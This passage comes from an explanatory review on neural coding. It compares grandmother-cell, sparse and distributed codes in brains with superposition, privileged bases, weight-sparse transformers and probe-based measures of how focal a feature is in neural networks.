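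They concluded that *a* most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%, with an average of 0.54% under the five-standard-deviation rule. At that level, a typical picture would activate about five million neurons. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 of them.

The model assumes that all neurons have the same sparseness, which doesn't fit the data perfectly. It predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the average was about eight. The number of pictures that produced responses was close to the prediction (16.4 against 17.9), so fewer neurons responded, each to more pictures, than predicted. Some of the unresponsive units may not represent objects. When the researchers left out half of the unresponsive units, the average sparseness rose to 0.9%.

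Other biases have the opposite effect. Patients saw mostly familiar things, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones, and electrodes miss cells that stay silent throughout a session. Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, argue that such biases are strong enough to hide true grandmother cells. A neuron that responds to one thing in 20,000 will seem unresponsive in almost any experiment. Waydo and colleagues accordingly treat their figure as an upper bound and accept that some neurons may be more selective. The recordings show that the responsive neurons found so far are not strict grandmother cells, but they can't show that no such cells exist.

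Even so, a code of this kind can be read from very few neurons. If there are 20,000 things and each neuron responds to a random 0.5% of them, one neuron firing leaves 100 candidates. Two neurons that respond to Aniston will have only about 0.5 other things in common on average, and three will have about 0.0025. Someone who saw three of these neurons fire together could therefore recognise her almost without error, assuming that the neurons are independent and reliable. If each neuron responded to half of all things, the same certainty would take about 23 neurons. "Is Jennifer Aniston" can be nearly focal even in a brain where every neuron responds to dozens of unrelated things.

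### Responding to one thing or meaning one thing

Bowers defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that codes for only one thing, even if other things also make it fire. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* (2018) uses a similar definition, in which each localist neuron responds most strongly to one category, and an observer can infer the category from that neuron alone. Any number of neurons may share the same category.

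McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading shows why one might want this looser definition. The model has one unit per word, so it is localist by design at the word level. But the input "blur" also partially activates the unit for "blue", because the words share letters. An experimenter who recorded from the "blue" unit would see it respond to two words and might conclude that the code was distributed.

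Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), object that Bowers never explains what "codes for" means. They suggest he must mean where a network stores its knowledge. In the reading model, only the connections of one unit record that "time" is a word, and without that unit the model no longer treats it as one. But knowledge held in a few connections can still produce a pattern of activity across many units, so recordings of activity don't settle where the knowledge is. If he does mean this, the relevant evidence comes from removing cells, as Lettvin's surgeon did.

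It is also unclear what counts as "one thing." Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded a multi-unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one landmark.

Plaut and McClelland illustrate this problem with a piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten one morning in 2009. He encountered it only once, so he can't have had a neuron for it and must have recognised it through experience with other pieces of toast. A localist could propose a unit for toast in general, but people can also tell buttered toast from dry toast and one kind of bread from another. However many such units the localist adds, some distinction that matters in some situation will be missing. If the localist instead stores a unit for every piece ever seen, recognising a new piece draws on many units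 at once, so the knowledge is distributed.

Bowers answered in the same year and repeated the answer in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. The answer is that the theory covers only familiar classes of things. A person needs a unit for a particular tulip only if they can tell that tulip from others. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the tulip's individual look may come from neurons active at lower levels of the visual system.

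This reply answers the objection that there are too few neurons for everything a person might ever see, but it is less successful against the argument about toast. If lower-level neurons carry the distinctions within a class, then a localist unit signals that something is toast, and a distributed pattern represents everything else about it. Plaut and McClelland could accept much of that arrangement. The remaining disagreement is whether recognizing the class itself depends on units dedicated to it.

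Bowers makes the same complaint about a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who found that neurons in monkeys' face areas each measured one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", with about 200 neurons together encoding a face. Chang and Tsao took this as evidence against cells for individual faces. But the monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, and localists don't expect a neuron to be dedicated to a face the animal doesn't know. The objection is fair, though localists still have no positive evidence from these cells. A test would need faces that the monkeys knew well.

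The localist reading of the human recordings also faces a numerical objection. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli of Waydo and colleagues might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland reply that if each neuron stood for one thing, *a* would equal 1/*U*, and even the low estimate of 0.2% would leave only 500 things for the whole system to represent. That is far too few to cover everything a person can recognise, but it might be enough for a system that signals which things are recent or familiar. Waydo and colleagues mention that the neurons could do this, in which case each might respond to one or a few of the hundreds of things being tracked at the time. Such a neuron could stand for Aniston this week and for something else later, which is not what localists usually mean.

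Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, respond to the confusion over terms by proposing to measure sparseness instead. They regard distributed, localist and grandmother-cell codes as points on one continuum, and doubt that the whole brain uses one scheme. Plaut and McClelland think two scales are necessary, one for the fraction of neurons that a stimulus activates and one for how unrelated the things are that activate a given neuron. A neuron in a rat's hippocampus, for instance, may be active in only a small part of each room the rat visits, yet in completely different parts of two similar rooms. Its activity is sparse, but no single description covers the places where it is active. The second scale corresponds to the difference between monosemantic and polysemantic units, which a measure of sparseness alone does not capture.

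### Sparse and mixed codes

*Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* (2013) lists several practical advantages of sparse codes: they are easy to read, they use few spikes and therefore little energy, and linking two percepts requires changing only a few connections. In the extreme case of one neuron per percept, changing a single connection is enough. The drawbacks are that each neuron is idle most of the time and that losing a few neurons can erase a memory.

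How sparse the brain's code is depends on the area and on the measurement. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman suggest that early sensory areas use distributed codes and higher areas use sparser ones. Yet *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) found very sparse activity in awake macaques in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Only about 0.5% of the recorded neurons reached half of their maximum response to a typical natural image. By contrast, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse, because moderate and low firing rates also carry information.

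These descriptions conflict less than they appear to. If most neurons respond weakly most of the time, counting only strong responses will make almost any area look sparse. The human estimates also depend on the cutoff. When Waydo and colleagues lowered their threshold from five standard deviations to three, average sparseness rose from 0.54% to 1.2%. Earlier researchers had reported about 33% in monkeys' superior temporal sulcus, another high-level visual area.

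A neuron may also respond to several things because the combination is useful. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order and then, depending on the task, either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Many neurons showed nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that they responded to particular combinations of picture, position and task in ways that were not just the sum of a response to each.

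Like the extra unit in the earlier XOR example, such neurons can make a feature readable by a weighted sum. A population with many such combinations lets later neurons learn a wide range of rules with linear readouts. Rigotti and colleagues could decode which task a monkey was doing after removing each neuron's average preference for one task over the other. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the activity spanned fewer dimensions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the mixing matters for performance. Because mixing makes more rules learnable, neurons could be hard to interpret even if the brain had plenty of them.

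Later human studies have found both kinds of code. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024), Jamali and colleagues recorded prefrontal neurons while people listened to sentences. Some neurons responded preferentially to words from one area of meaning, and the responses depended on what a word meant in its sentence rather than on its sound alone. These neurons are much less selective than grandmother cells, but they can make the representation of a broad feature fairly focal.

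*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (Courellis et al., 2024) looked at whole populations of neurons. Patients had to learn which response went with each picture under two hidden rules that switched without warning. Once patients had learned to infer the current rule, a decoder trained to identify it from hippocampal activity on some pictures also worked on others. This is evidence for a distributed code in which the rule has a consistent direction across pictures, even if no neuron is devoted to it.

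Recent work suggests that neurons that respond to particular people represent them more abstractly than earlier work had indicated. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) argued that neurons in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory details, and that a full memory combines their activity with that of neurons elsewhere in the cortex that do. A 2025 study by Rey and other colleagues, *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, found that such neurons responded to a person in much the same way whichever story the person appeared in. Both papers support Bowers's view that a neuron can stand for an identity rather than an image, but neither shows that a neuron stands for only one identity.

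### Information that the brain can use and information that it does use

If a person's recognition of Aniston depended on the cells that respond to her, destroying those cells should leave the person unable to recognise her but still able to recognise everyone else. *Grandmother cells: much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object, and takes this as evidence that grandmother cells have no causal role. The argument is weaker if cells for the same thing are scattered among cells for other things, because no stroke or operation could then destroy them selectively, and a localist would also expect no such cases.

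Evidence for distributed codes has a related weakness, because a classifier can extract information that the brain never uses. Bouton, Chambon and colleagues tried to separate the information a classifier can extract from the information the brain uses in *Focal versus distributed temporal cortex activity for speech sound category assignment* (2018). Torroba Hennigen and colleagues borrowed the word "focal" from this neuroscience study and applied it to language models. Participants heard artificial syllables on a scale from "ba" to "da" and reported which they had heard. The syllables differed only in the second formant, a band of frequencies that helps listeners distinguish the two consonants.

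Brain scans of 16 volunteers and magnetic recordings from another 31 pointed to a small region in the right temporal lobe whose activity followed changes in the formant. Three epilepsy patients then did a similar task, with "ga" as a third syllable, while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. One patient had six electrode shafts, one of which passed through the region and had five recording sites.

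In that patient, a classifier could identify the syllable from any single site on the auditory shaft, but not from any single site on the other five shafts. When it combined all the sites on a shaft, it also succeeded on four of those five, even though they showed little or no response to the syllables. On that evidence alone, one might conclude that the brain identifies syllables with a distributed code.

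Bouton and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials to find out which activity mattered for the patient's decision. Consistent differences appeared only at the three deepest sites on the auditory shaft, starting about 150 milliseconds after the sound began. The classifier's performance at the deepest site peaked at about 370 milliseconds, when activity no longer differed between correct and incorrect trials. The classifier therefore relied partly on activity that came too late to affect the decision.

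The researchers then pooled recordings from all three patients and left out the auditory shaft. The classifier could no longer identify syllables in the first 300 milliseconds, but it still could at 600 milliseconds. They infer that the information starts in one region and then spreads through the language network, where it may serve other purposes.

Comparing correct and incorrect trials gives only correlational evidence, so Bouton and colleagues sought causal evidence from a patient with damage to one of the regions they had identified. The patient had severe difficulty telling "ba" from "da", but could still tell "da" from "ta", which differ in timing rather than in the second formant. The impairment was thus specific to the cue that the damaged region processes, and distributed activity did not compensate for the loss. Bouton and colleagues caution that a single patient does not support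 a general conclusion. They also could not run the opposite test of disrupting the distributed activity while leaving the focal region intact.

"Focal" in this study refers to a place in the brain. Each electrode site picks up the combined activity of many neurons, so the syllable could be focal at the scale of brain regions and still be distributed over the neurons within a region. The study therefore doesn't support grandmother cells. Its lesson for work on artificial networks is that a probe that succeeds with many dimensions together doesn't show that the network uses them together, because the feature may have a more compact source somewhere earlier.

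## What leads a network to give a feature its own unit

Neuroscientists have to study whatever code a brain already uses, but researchers who work on artificial networks can change the data, the architecture or the training procedure and see whether features move onto single units. The conditions that matter most are how many features the network has to represent with the available dimensions and whether anything distinguishes the axes from other directions.

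### Telling items apart and reading several at once

A layer with 100 on-off units can represent 100 items if each item has its own unit. If each item is instead a pattern of exactly five active units, the number of possible items is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

A linear classifier can recognise any item as long as only one is present at a time. It adds up the item's five units and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds 4.5. The item itself gives 5, and any other item gives at most 4.

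This stops working when two items are present. If their patterns don't overlap, ten units are on, and 252 patterns fit within those ten. The classifiers for all 252 items give a positive output, although only two of the items are present. Reading several items at once requires patterns that overlap less, and far fewer such patterns exist.

| Most units that two patterns may share | Items that can be present at once | Number of patterns |
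|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 75,287,520 |
| 2 | 2 | at most 16,170 |
| 1 | 4 | at most 495 |
| 0 | any number | 20 |

In the second row, two present items can each switch on two of an absent item's units, for a total of four, which is still below the threshold. There are 161,700 possible trios of units. Each pattern contains ten trios and no two patterns can share one, so there can be at most 16,170 patterns. In the last row, the patterns share no units, so giving each item a single unit would be more efficient and would leave room for 100 items.

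Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved how this trade-off scales when activations can take any value. Suppose there are *m* features, of which at most *k* are present in any input. Each feature *j* has a vector aⱼ with *d* entries, and the layer's activations are the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value zⱼ. A linear probe for feature *i* multiplies the activations by its own weights bᵢ, which gives

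z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + z_m(bᵢ·a_m)

The term for feature *i* is the signal, and the other terms are interference. If the *m* feature vectors have length 1 and random directions in *d* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is on the order of √(log m / d). With *k* features present, each with a value between −1 and 1, the interference can add up to about *k* times that. Keeping the interference below a fixed level therefore requires on the order of k² log m dimensions.

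Garg and colleagues also proved that any choice of vectors and probes needs at least on the order of (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, so no other choice can do much better. Adding a threshold or an activation function to the probe doesn't change the bound much. A nonlinear method that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, but a single neuron in the next layer can't do this search.

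The first bound depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, as Ng's did on the number of dimensions, so adding features raises it only slightly. But increasing the number of features present at once from 10 to 20 quadruples it. A layer can therefore make a huge number of features linearly readable if few of them occur together, though in a layer of 768 units, at most 768 of them can have a unit to themselves. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't tell us how many features would be readable in a layer of that size. They also require the probes to work for every combination of *k* features, and a network that can tolerate errors on rare combinations may store more.

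### Which features get a dimension of their own

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network divides up too few dimensions, using models small enough to analyse completely. The input is a list of *n* numbers, each of which stands for a feature. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden dimensions and tries to reconstruct it:

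h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature *i*. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σ over inputs of Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the final ReLU, the network always represents the *m* most important features and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how rare the features are. In one experiment, 20 features of decreasing importance had to fit into five dimensions. When the features were always present, the network again kept the top five, each at right angles to the others. As the features became rarer, the network stored more than five, in overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped first, but eventually even the most important ones did.

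The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Let *p* = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and let the two features have importance 1 and *I*. The network can drop either feature, or it can store both, one as a positive number and the other as a negative number.

If the network drops the second feature, its best constant output for that feature is the average, which gives an expected loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). If it drops the first instead, the loss is p/3 − p²/4. If the two features share the dimension, the network makes no error when only one is present, because the sign identifies it. When both are present, they partly cancel and each reconstruction is off by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. The table gives the losses when each feature is present 30% of the time.

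| Importance of second feature | Drop second | Drop first | Share | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0078 | 0.0775 | 0.0165 | Drop second |
| 1 | 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 | Share |
| 10 | 0.7750 | 0.0775 | 0.1650 | Drop first |

So the same feature can be absent, stored in superposition or alone on its dimension, depending only on its importance relative to the other feature. Sharing works better when features are rare, because the loss from sharing shrinks with *p*² and the loss from dropping a feature shrinks roughly with *p*. If each feature is present only 10% of the time, sharing gives the lowest loss in all three rows. With equal importance, it gives the lowest loss whenever *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%.

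Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of feature importance and rarity, and the results matched their theoretical calculation. A small change in importance or rarity could abruptly move a feature from its own dimension to a shared one.

To measure partial sharing, they defined a feature's dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. It is 1 for a feature with a dimension to itself and 1/2 for each member of a pair that points in opposite directions. Five equally important, rare features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon, and each has a dimensionality of 2/5.

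Features that often appeared together tended to end up at right angles, while features that rarely or never did tended to share a dimension with opposite signs. Red and green share the colour unit in code (b) this way, with red positive and green negative. That one unit is enough to read either colour, so sharing a dimension doesn't always make a feature distributed.

The toy model's features are mostly independent, their importance is fixed in advance, and the network only has to copy them. Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks. The trade-off between the benefit of storing another feature and the interference it causes probably generalises better than the exact thresholds or the pentagon arrangements of features.

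### What makes an axis special

A feature can have a dimension to itself without having a unit to itself. Let R be any rotation of the toy model's hidden space. Rotating every column of W leaves the output unchanged, because RᵀR is the identity matrix:

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

The rotated network has the same loss, so training has no reason to prefer a solution in which features lie along the axes. The same holds wherever a linear map V reads a hidden vector *h*. If *h* becomes Rh, replacing V with VRᵀ cancels the change:

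(VRᵀ)(Rh) = Vh

A nonlinear function σ that acts on each coordinate separately prevents the hidden units from being rotated freely, because applying a rotation R before σ gives the same result as applying it after only if σ(Rz) = Rσ(z) for every vector *z*. For example, suppose σ is ReLU and R is the 45-degree rotation that carries *z* = (1, −1) to (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves (1.41, 0) as it is, and rotating back gives (1, −1), but applying ReLU directly to *z* gives (1, 0). The only rotations or reflections that satisfy the condition for ReLU are those that just reorder the units.

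This is why MLP neurons have a privileged basis, and why features plausibly line up with them, though this is not guaranteed. By the same argument, residual stream units should be no more meaningful than random directions.

Elhage and colleagues tested the argument in their toy model by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, common features each got their own neuron. As the features became rarer, more neurons responded to several of them, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

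The effect depends on whether the network uses the nonlinearity. Copying the input doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and when the researchers let the network add a constant to each neuron, the network used those constants to push all the activations above zero, where ReLU changes nothing. So they also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require the nonlinearity, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Features aligned with neurons in those networks too.

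Measurements of the residual stream don't fully fit this argument. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, large values would be spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates of a vector would roughly follow a bell curve. The measured distribution had much heavier tails, but a random rotation made it almost exactly bell-shaped.

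These special axes weren't necessary for the model's performance. LayerNorm, a step that rescales each vector, depends slightly on the axes. Once it was replaced with a version that doesn't, rotating the whole trained model had almost no effect on its loss. Other models were trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from it and write to it. They performed as well as the original, and their residual streams had no special axes.

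The main remaining candidate was the training procedure, in particular Adam, the optimiser commonly used for language models. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple η of the gradient G from the weights W. Applying a rotation R to both simply rotates the result, because RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG). Adam also divides each entry of the update by a running measure of that entry's recent size. Like ReLU, this works on each coordinate separately, so it doesn't commute with rotation. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with a direct comparison in which language models trained with stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in the residual stream.

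Training also produces most of the slight advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for residual units over random directions. They compared pairs of models from Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints. The models in each pair differed only in their random seed. They matched every unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other and measured how much a random rotation weakened the match. Before training, rotation lowered the average correlation by 0.003, which was not distinguishable from zero. By the end of training, the drop was 0.014, and most of the increase came late in training.

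One possibility is that Adam acts through the MLP blocks. If a few MLP neurons supply most of the input to a residual dimension, that dimension may take on their selectivity. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) raises another possibility, that the residual stream keeps later layers roughly aligned with the axes of the input embedding. There is no direct evidence for either yet.

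### Local codes in small trained networks

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reviews mixed evidence on single neurons and describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency towards local coding. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) investigated which conditions strengthen this tendency in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort 500-bit patterns into ten classes. All patterns in a class shared a block of 50 ones, and the remaining bits were random.

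The researchers counted a hidden unit as a local code for a class, making the class perfectly focal, if the unit's activations for that class did not overlap with its activations for any other pattern. The data set was small enough for them to check every pattern, which is impossible with a neuron in a patient's brain. For a class with 50 of the 500 patterns, a random ordering has less than a one in 10⁶⁹ chance of putting all 50 at one end.

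Local codes usually made up between 0% and 10% of the hidden units. They were more common when each class had fewer examples, and when the random part of the patterns contained few ones, so that the shared block stood out. Randomly deleting ones from the shared block made local codes rarer, and there were none when about 40% of the block was gone. Even then, the density of ones in the block was nearly twice that in the rest of the pattern, so the networks could use a moderately reliable cue without giving it a unit.

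The standard networks had to produce a 50-bit pattern for each class. When the researchers gave each class its own output unit instead, very few local codes appeared in the hidden layer. They suggest that a network benefits from having some local codes but doesn't need to develop more if the output layer already provides them. If so, the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier, which has one output unit per class, probably contains few units devoted to those classes.

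Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step, had the opposite effect when it was strong. The average number of local codes was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. Gale and colleagues' explanation is that, with 20% dropout, a fully distributed code loses about a fifth of its information at every step. A single-unit code loses everything a fifth of the time but is otherwise intact. Duplicate units make a total loss much less likely, since two independent copies, for example, are both off only 4% of the time.

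These results show that ordinary training can produce single-unit codes without explicitly encouraging them. But the data contained an obvious shortcut for each of the ten classes, and the networks reached 100% accuracy. There was therefore little competition for units, whereas a language model has far more features to store.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make features line up with neurons in full-sized language models by changing the nonlinearity in the MLP blocks. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each input by its softmax weight:

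SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU multiplies each input by its softmax weight. These weights add up to 1, and the largest inputs get most of the total. SoLU therefore leaves the vector (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly unchanged, but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature on one neuron keeps nearly all its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it.

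On its own, SoLU made language models perform like models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU recovered almost all of the lost performance. Three evaluators looked at passages that strongly activated randomly chosen neurons, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They had one to two minutes to find a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and about 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

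The LayerNorm step is also the main reason for doubt, because it rescales every vector to a standard size. A distributed feature that SoLU has shrunk can therefore regain its strength if no neuron is strongly active. One of the researchers checked about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is consistent with the network still storing other features across many neurons at low strength. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to find while hiding others.

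The researchers later became more pessimistic about the measure. It relied on each neuron's strongest activations, and further experiments suggested that these are a poor guide to the weaker ones, especially in a model designed to make the strong ones clean. The evaluators also judged how consistent each neuron was, but a consistent neuron, such as the one for French nouns, can still miss most cases of a broader feature. The increase from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence of cleaner neurons, but only indirect evidence of more focal features.

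### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from only a few residual dimensions, so it can't read a feature well if that feature is spread over hundreds of them. Training therefore favours features that need few dimensions.

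The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models with the same overall loss.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it is a focal representation of the mark's type. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

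Another circuit tracks whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and storing the result on one residual dimension. Gao and colleagues realised that the average must fall as a list gets longer, and predicted that the model would fail to detect nesting in long lists. This happened, even in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's small size.

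For a given size, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the models larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both interpretability and prediction. The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones. Even in the sparse models, some concepts remained spread over several units that also did other things.

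*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication from early 2026, mostly confirmed that sparse training leads to smaller circuits, but found that the search for circuits can give a misleading picture of the model. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, compared with about 10 nodes for a sensible pronoun task. Some units also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the extracted circuit. A small circuit may therefore show what the remaining units can do once the others are fixed, rather than what they normally do. The replication set removed units to zero instead of their average, which made its circuits smaller and possibly less faithful.

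Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by studying one weight at a time over general text. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed only if its rule also worked on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed. In two story-writing models with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one, so the benefit of sparse training doesn't depend on the circuit search. But a weight connects two units, and a simple rule for the connection doesn't prove that either unit carries a whole feature.

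Removing weights after training may not have the same effect. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer and trained it further to recover its accuracy. The remaining weights formed more clearly separated groups, but the circuits for individual image classes contained slightly more units than before, and the neurons that mattered most for a class were no better at identifying it. One possible reason is that the features had already formed in the dense network, and removing connections put little pressure on them to move to different units. The comparison isn't exact because Zhang studied images and removed a smaller share of the weights.

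Other researchers are trying to get the benefits of a sparse model without training one. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) decomposes the weights of existing dense transformers to look for sparse circuits. Special methods may be less necessary than they seemed, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models already involve relatively few MLP neurons.

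## Measuring focality by counting the dimensions a classifier needs

A trained network rarely encodes a feature entirely in one unit or evenly across all units. Researchers usually measure how focal a feature is by finding the smallest number of hidden dimensions from which a probe can predict it with a stated accuracy.

### The count and the curve behind it

Let acc(C) be the accuracy, on held-out examples, of a probe trained only on the dimensions in the set C. The best accuracy available from *k* dimensions is

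a(k) = the largest acc(C) among all sets C of k dimensions

and the dimension count for a required accuracy A is

count(A) = the smallest k for which a(k) ≥ A

The count also depends on the type of probe. For the XOR feature described earlier, count(100%) is 2 for a probe with one extra ReLU unit, but a linear probe can't reach 100% with any number of dimensions.

Researchers need three separate sets of labeled examples: one to train the probes, one to choose the dimensions and one to measure the final accuracy. Without the last set, luck would inflate the measured accuracy. On 100 examples split evenly between two classes, a probe on a useless dimension gets about 50 right, give or take 5. With 768 independent useless dimensions, the best probe gets about 66 right by luck, and its dimension would look informative until it was tested on new examples.

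To see how the count behaves, suppose a layer has 16 dimensions and its inputs come from two equally common classes. Each dimension has independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. In a focal code, the first dimension averages +2 for one class and −2 for the other, and the remaining 15 contain only noise. In a spread code, all 16 dimensions average +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. The two codes are rotations of each other, because their class averages are equally far from zero (16 × 0.5² = 2²) and rotating the noise doesn't change its distribution.

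The best probe on *k* dimensions of the spread code simply adds them up. The sum averages +0.5k or −0.5k, and its noise has a standard deviation of √k. The probe is right unless the noise pushes the sum across zero, so its accuracy is

Φ(0.5k / √k) = Φ(2√(k/16))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The table also includes a mixed code, in which the first dimension averages ±1.5 and the other 15 share the rest of the separation equally, at about ±0.34 each.

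| Dimensions read | Focal code | Spread code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 76.0% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 97.7% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| 11 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| 16 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

An ordinary probe on the whole layer reaches 97.7% accuracy on all three codes, so its accuracy can't distinguish them. They differ in how many dimensions the probe needs to reach 90%. The focal code needs one, and the spread code needs seven, because six give only 89.0%.

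A single threshold can hide differences between the codes. At 90%, the focal and mixed codes both have a count of 1. At 95%, the counts are 1 for the focal code, 5 for the mixed code and 11 for the spread code. At 65%, all three counts are 1, and none of the codes reaches 98% with any number of dimensions. The full curve of accuracy against *k* avoids this problem because it shows both the accuracy of the best single dimension and how much adding dimensions improves it.

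### Searching for the best dimensions

The definition requires the best set of *k* dimensions, but a vector of 768 numbers has nearly 2 × 10²² subsets of ten. Choosing the best subset is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

Greedy search is the standard shortcut. It tries each dimension alone and keeps the best, then tries each remaining dimension together with that one, and so on. The search can miss dimensions that are useful only in combination, so the greedy count may be higher than the true minimum.

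Selecting dimensions one at a time is also slow if every trial requires a new probe. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions takes 768 probes for the first choice, 767 for the second and so on down to 719 for the last, or 37,175 in total for one grammatical property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues considered this impractical for probes that need many rounds of training, especially since they wanted to study many properties in 36 languages.

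Training one linear probe on all the dimensions and then deleting the weights of those outside the chosen set often leaves the wrong weights for the rest. Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 are exact copies, and dimension 3 is equally informative but independent. A probe trained on all three may give them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Without dimension 2, the best weights for dimensions 1 and 3 are equal, but the probe still has 0.5 and 1.

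### A probe that needs training only once

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' solution was a probe that models the activations themselves. For each value *v* of a property, such as past or present for tense, it describes the activations with a multivariate Gaussian distribution. The distribution has a mean vector μ_v, with one entry per dimension, and a covariance matrix Σ_v, which records how much each dimension varies and how each pair varies together.

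Training estimates μ_v, Σ_v and the frequency p(v) of each value from labeled words. For 768 dimensions, Σ_v contains 295,296 different numbers, but some values in the study occurred in only a little over 100 distinct words. The researchers therefore combined the data with a prior, a starting assumption that the dimensions vary independently, which keeps the estimate usable when there are fewer words than dimensions.

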